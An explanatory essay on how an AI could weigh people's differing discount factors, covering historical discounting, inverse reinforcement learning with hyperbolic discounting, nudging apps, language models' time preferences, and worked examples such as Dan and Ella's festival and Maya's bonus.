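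Pitis prefers *historical discounting*, which lets old weights fade gradually. The AI chooses a number η between 0 and 1 and updates each person's number by the rule

new *y*ᵢ = η × old *y*ᵢ × γᵢ/*g* + (1 − η) × *w*ᵢ,

where *w*ᵢ is the weight that the person would get in a fresh start. With η = 1, the AI never departs from its original plan, and with η = 0 it starts again at every step.

Suppose Dan and Ella each have a fresh weight of 1, and *g* is 0.9. With η = 0.95, Dan's weight settles at about 11% of Ella's instead of falling towards zero, and in year ten the AI still waits for the better festival, as planned. With η = 0.8, his weight settles at 36% of hers, and the AI breaks the plan. A designer therefore has to choose between giving Dan a larger say and having the AI keep more of its promises.

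Pitis tests the method on a procrastinator whose tastes change. Over the first ten steps, the person gradually stops wanting to play all the time and starts to value an occasional day off. The last column of the table shows the value of the resulting plan under the person's first-day preferences.

| η | What the person does | Value on the first day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Plays for 5 steps, then once every 10 | 2.635 |
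| 0.5 | Plays for 3 steps, then once every 10 | 2.932 |
| 0.9 | Plays once, works for 14 steps, then plays once every 10 | 3.105 |
| 0.98 | Plays once, works for 50 steps, then plays once every 10 | 3.198 |
| 1 | Plays once, then always works | 3.200 |

With η = 0.98, the person's first self loses almost nothing. Later selves get their days off, but only after fifty steps, which is a long time if each step is a year. The table is a calculation for one imaginary person, so it doesn't show how the method would work in an AI that serves a town.

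The choice of *g* now matters because the fresh weights in the formula don't change with it. If *g* is 0.7 instead of 0.9 and η is 0.95, Ella's number grows by more than 22% a year without limit, while Dan's settles at about 0.16. His share of the total again falls towards zero, which the designer chose historical discounting to prevent. Setting *g* to the highest individual discount factor avoids the problem, but Pitis warns against accepting a value just because it seems to work.

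## Learning how far ahead a person cares

All the rules for combining Dan's and Ella's preferences require their discount factors. Nobody knows their own discount factor, so an AI would have to infer it. Freeman hoped his AI could estimate it along with people's utilities, but each estimate depends on the other.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers the rewards that would explain a person's actions. The method starts with an assumption about how rewards lead to actions, such as that people usually pick whatever is best for them, and searches for rewards that would make the observed actions likely.

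A short horizon and different values can explain the same action equally well. Suppose an AI watches a gardener plant vegetables worth 1 a year instead of an apple tree that yields nothing for five years. The gardener might value the apples at 3 a year with a discount factor of 0.8, or at 1.2 a year with a discount factor of 0.95. Either way, the tree is worth slightly less to the gardener than the vegetables. The difference matters once the AI helps with something else. If a bond costs 10 and pays 15 after five years, a gardener with the lower discount factor values it at 4.9 and should refuse it, while one with the higher factor values it at 11.6 and should buy it.

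### Ten now or fifteen next month

Suppose someone takes 10 today over 15 next month. They may be impatient, with a monthly discount factor below 2/3. They may be patient but think the 15 has less than a two-in-three chance of arriving. Or they may need the 10 today for a train ticket to a job that pays 20.

An AI that can ask further questions can separate these explanations. If a bank the person trusts holds the 15, only someone who doubted they would be paid switches to waiting. If the AI repeats the original offer after payday, only someone who was short of money switches. An AI that just watches people has to wait for such situations to come up. One person may also be impatient, doubtful and short of money at the same time.

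*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl, 2022) treats a discount as the chance that a reward will still be available. If the risk of losing the reward is constant and known, discounting is geometric, as it is for an agent that may be stopped at random. If the risk is constant but the person doesn't know how large it is, discounting can be hyperbolic, which psychologists associate with impatience.

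For example, a doubter might think a reward promised in *t* months has a 1/(1 + *t*) chance of arriving. The doubter takes 10 today over 15 next month, but prefers 15 in thirteen months to 10 in twelve. An impatient hyperbolic discounter with κ = 1 per month makes the same choices. The two differ only when the twelve months are up and the impatient person takes the 10. The doubter, having seen the promise hold for a year, puts the chance that it holds for another month at 13/14 and waits for the 15. The AI therefore learns more from watching one person reconsider an old choice than from asking many new questions on the same day.

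### Temptation and false beliefs

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a program that considers several of these explanations at once. It watches someone walk through a small grid of streets to find lunch. It then compares many possible walkers, who differ in how much they like each restaurant, which restaurants they believe are open, how steeply they discount and how randomly they act. Each walker chooses an action with a probability proportional to

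e^(α × expected utility),

where a larger α means fewer random choices. The program gives more credence to walkers who would have been likely to take the observed route.

Some of the possible walkers discount hyperbolically. They are *sophisticated* if they foresee their own changes of mind and *naive* if they don't. Suppose a doughnut brings 10 when the walker eats it and −6 one step later, while a vegetarian café brings 2 and then 6. The café has the higher total, 8 compared with 4. With κ = 1, a walker three steps from the doughnut shop and four from the café values the café at 1.4 and the doughnut at 1.3, so she sets out for the café. At the door of the doughnut shop, she values the doughnut at 7 and the café at only 3. A naive walker goes in, while a sophisticated one would have taken a longer route that avoids the shop.

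If someone heads for the café and ends up with a doughnut, the program infers that the walker either acts very randomly or is naive. A naive walker must like the café more than the doughnut shop, since she set out for it, but not enough to resist the doughnut.

Evans and colleagues compared the program with human judges. In the first experiment, 120 people knew that the walker had accurate beliefs and had gone to the café twice before. They found temptation the most plausible explanation, whether the walker gave in to it or took the long way round. In the second, 71 people who lacked this information wrote their own explanations. False beliefs and simple preferences now ranked above temptation, and the program's three leading explanations matched the judges'.

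In the third experiment, 50 people saw the walker eat doughnuts twice and reach the café once, by the long route. The program gave a 59% probability that she preferred the café, and 54% of the people thought she did. A program that ignores temptation would infer that she prefers doughnuts and treat the café visit as a random mistake.

The third result is weak, because 54% of 50 people is only 27, barely more than half. The walker is also imaginary, so nobody can check what she values. Agreement with human judges shows that the program reasons somewhat like people do, and people may be wrong about each other. Evans and colleagues wanted future work to find a different standard.

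### What a wrong assumption costs

Suppose Ella, whose yearly discount factor is 0.9, gives up something worth $10 today for a benefit ten years away. The benefit must be worth at least $29 to her when it arrives. An AI that assumes a factor of 0.8 concludes that it must be worth at least $93. The mistake does no harm if the AI only makes the same kind of choice for her, because it discounts its overestimate by the same wrong factor. But if the benefit becomes available tomorrow, the AI might spend $80 of Ella's money on something worth $30 to her.

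Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, find that very mild errors in the assumed link between rewards and actions can lead to very large errors in the inferred rewards. They measure these reward errors with a metric that is zero exactly when two sets of rewards rank all plans the same way. They don't compare the reward numbers directly, because two sets of tiny rewards can look almost the same and still rank every plan in opposite orders.

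Knowing how the person discounts doesn't solve the whole problem. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of someone with κ = 1 deciding whether to join a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising at the next step has a reward of −16, and the benefit one step later is worth 30. At the start, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the person joins. After joining, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they go home without exercising.

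No discount factor makes it worthwhile to pay for a gym membership and then go home, so an AI that assumes geometric discounting can't explain this behaviour with the person's true rewards. It might conclude that the person values the membership itself. An AI that assumes hyperbolic discounting can explain the behaviour, but it still has to decide whether helping means getting the person to the gym or letting them go home. Skalse and Abate prove that, in general, even perfect knowledge of how such a person behaves doesn't reveal enough about their rewards to determine which plan is best. Their analysis also covers people with a moving horizon, who always plan a fixed number of steps ahead.

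### Learning from several people at once

Watching more people can help if they want the same thing. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) assumes that several experts share one set of rewards but each has their own discount factor. The method is meant for cases such as intensive care, where doctors all want the patient to recover but some take patients off a ventilator sooner than others.

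Under this assumption, each extra expert adds one equation for every action in every situation, but only one unknown for every situation, plus one for the expert's discount factor. With enough experts, few combinations of rewards and discount factors fit all the equations. Yao and colleagues prove that if the AI assumes the wrong discount factors, there may be no rewards that fit, or exactly one set that fits and is false. The second case is worse because the AI gets no sign that its assumption was wrong.

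They tested this on three small simulated problems, such as choosing between a small reward nearby and a large one far away. With three experts, a search through discount factors in steps of 0.01 only found rewards that fitted when all three factors were correct. When the researchers removed one of the three experts from one problem, every pair of discount factors they tried had rewards that fitted, and about 40% of those rewards gave poor results on new tasks.

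Yao and colleagues also developed two programs that search for the rewards and discount factors together. On the same problems, the programs recovered the order of the experts' discount factors, which is enough to tell which doctor is more patient, but not their exact values.

The assumption of shared rewards doesn't suit the residents of a town. Suppose Carol plants an oak for her grandchildren and Bill, who has no family, doesn't. A program that assumes they value the oak equally has to attribute the difference to patience and give Bill a low discount factor. It may then neglect the care he will need next year, even though he wants that care as much as Carol does. If the program instead gives each person entirely separate rewards, Carol's choices reveal nothing about Bill's patience, and there is no longer an advantage to watching several people. Yao and colleagues leave the case where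 both rewards and horizons differ to future work.

### When an accurate model helps an AI that nudges

An AI may not need an exact model of how someone discounts future rewards if it only has to decide when to remind them of their goals. *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions* (Moore, Nofshin and colleagues, 2025) studies an AI that nudges people towards a goal such as doing their physiotherapy. Each nudge makes a person more far-sighted for one time step. The AI tries to send every nudge the person needs and as few unnecessary ones as possible.

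The people in the study discount hyperbolically, but the AI can treat them as geometric discounters with a factor of 1/(1 + κ). A hyperbolic curve falls most steeply in the first step, where the weight drops from 1 to 1/(1 + κ), so applying the same proportional drop at every step never makes a person look more patient than they are. Moore and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, an AI that uses this factor and assumes its nudges are fully effective never misses a necessary one. An AI that uses an older approximation, e^(−κ), has the same guarantee but sends more unnecessary nudges.

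Suppose κ = 1 and the person can have a distraction now or a goal worth 1 after two steps. The person values the goal at 1/3. The AI values it at 0.25 with a discount factor of 0.5, and at about 0.14 with the older factor of 0.37.

| Value of the distraction | Does the person need a nudge? | AI with factor 0.5 | AI with factor 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Yes | Nudges | Nudges |
| 0.3 | No | Nudges | Nudges |
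| 0.2 | No | Doesn't nudge | Nudges |

Moore and colleagues ran five simulations in each of 1,000 random environments. When the AI was given the effect of each action on the person's situation, the hyperbolic model did as well as an AI with perfect information. When the AI had to learn these effects, the simpler model with a factor of 1/(1 + κ) did better. The hyperbolic model still predicted people's values more accurately, but it missed more of the nudges they needed. It also took far more computing time, and adding more didn't help much.

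So an accurate model of impatience is useful mainly when the AI already understands everything else about the situation. The evidence comes only from simulated people whose κ the AI knew, and the simulations left out preference reversals, which are the main reason to use a hyperbolic model. A real app would have to estimate κ, perhaps by surveying people about whether they would take money now or later. Their answers could reflect doubt or need, as in the choice between 10 and 15.

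The AI in this study also knows from the start which goal is right for the person. If a real AI makes someone more patient and then infers their planning horizon from their later behavior, it is partly measuring its own influence.

### How far assistants adapt

A language model assistant usually has no separate program for estimating discount factors, so it has to base any adjustment on what it reads about the user. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* measures how far instructions can shift a model's choices by taking its average discount factor when told to be future-oriented and subtracting its average when told to be present-oriented. The largest possible difference was 0.33, between factors of 0.95 and 0.62.

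DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3 Mini, the two models that clearly followed these instructions, came close to this maximum. They also became more patient when told to answer as a finance minister and less patient when told they were living through a disaster. However, they adapted only partly to different identities. Of the other models, some gave the same answer in every trial, and some gave widely varying answers to the same question.

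A high score shows that a model follows instructions about time, but the model may still not match how much its user cares about the future. If a user's discount factor is 0.8, an assistant that jumps to 0.95 whenever the user mentions the future gives the future too much weight. The prompts also told the models to act as a man or a finance minister, rather than to help one. An assistant that becomes as impatient as its user in a disaster may imitate the user well, but the user might prefer help thinking about next month.

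What an assistant learns in one conversation may not carry over to another. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* suggests that a model's time preference is inconsistent between contexts.

### The horizon a person shows, states or would endorse

Suppose Maya, who is 30, asks an AI what to do with a bonus. She has spent every previous bonus within a year, so her choices show a one-year horizon. She tells the AI to plan forty years ahead, because she thinks responsible people do. If she spent a weekend going through her finances, she would settle on ten years, because she wants to retrain as a nurse and has little idea what she will want at 70. The table shows how much each use of the bonus would benefit her within each horizon.

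| Use of the bonus | 1 year (shown) | 10 years (would endorse) | 40 years (stated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Nursing course | 0 | 25 | 40 |
| Locked pension | 0 | 0 | 60 |

Suppose an AI is deciding whether to spend a woman's money on a holiday, a pension or a course. It would book the holiday if it inferred how far ahead she cares from her past choices, and lock the money in a pension if it relied on what she says. It would pay for the course only if it used the planning horizon she would endorse.

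Past choices are hard to fake, but they reflect temptation and need as well as values. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. An AI could correctly predict each time this person will smoke and still be wrong about what they want.

Asking people how far ahead they care gives the AI information that their choices can't, which matters because of Skalse and Abate's result on the limits of learning from behaviour alone. But the answers may be unreliable. Maya may say what sounds responsible, and residents who compete for a town's money have reasons to misstate their horizons.

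The planning horizon a person would endorse after reflection seems the best one for an AI to learn, since it accounts for both her temptations and her wish to sound responsible. However, nobody can observe it until she has reflected. An AI that predicts it may be wrong, and an AI that guides her reflection can influence the result by choosing what to show her first.

If the AI thinks the three horizons are equally likely, the course has the highest average benefit, about 22, compared with 20 for the pension and 10 for the holiday. But averaging over one person's possible horizons works like averaging over several people's horizons. If the AI recalculates every year without updating these probabilities, it can abandon its own plans, as it did with Dan and Ella's festival.

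Asking Maya is a better way to settle the question than calculating an answer. Leaving the bonus in an ordinary savings account for a month costs almost nothing and gives her time to go through her finances. The AI can point out that she has never kept a bonus for more than a year and that the pension would rule out the nursing course. If she still wants to plan forty years ahead, the AI should respect her decision, because the money is hers and the AI's prediction of what she would endorse was wrong.
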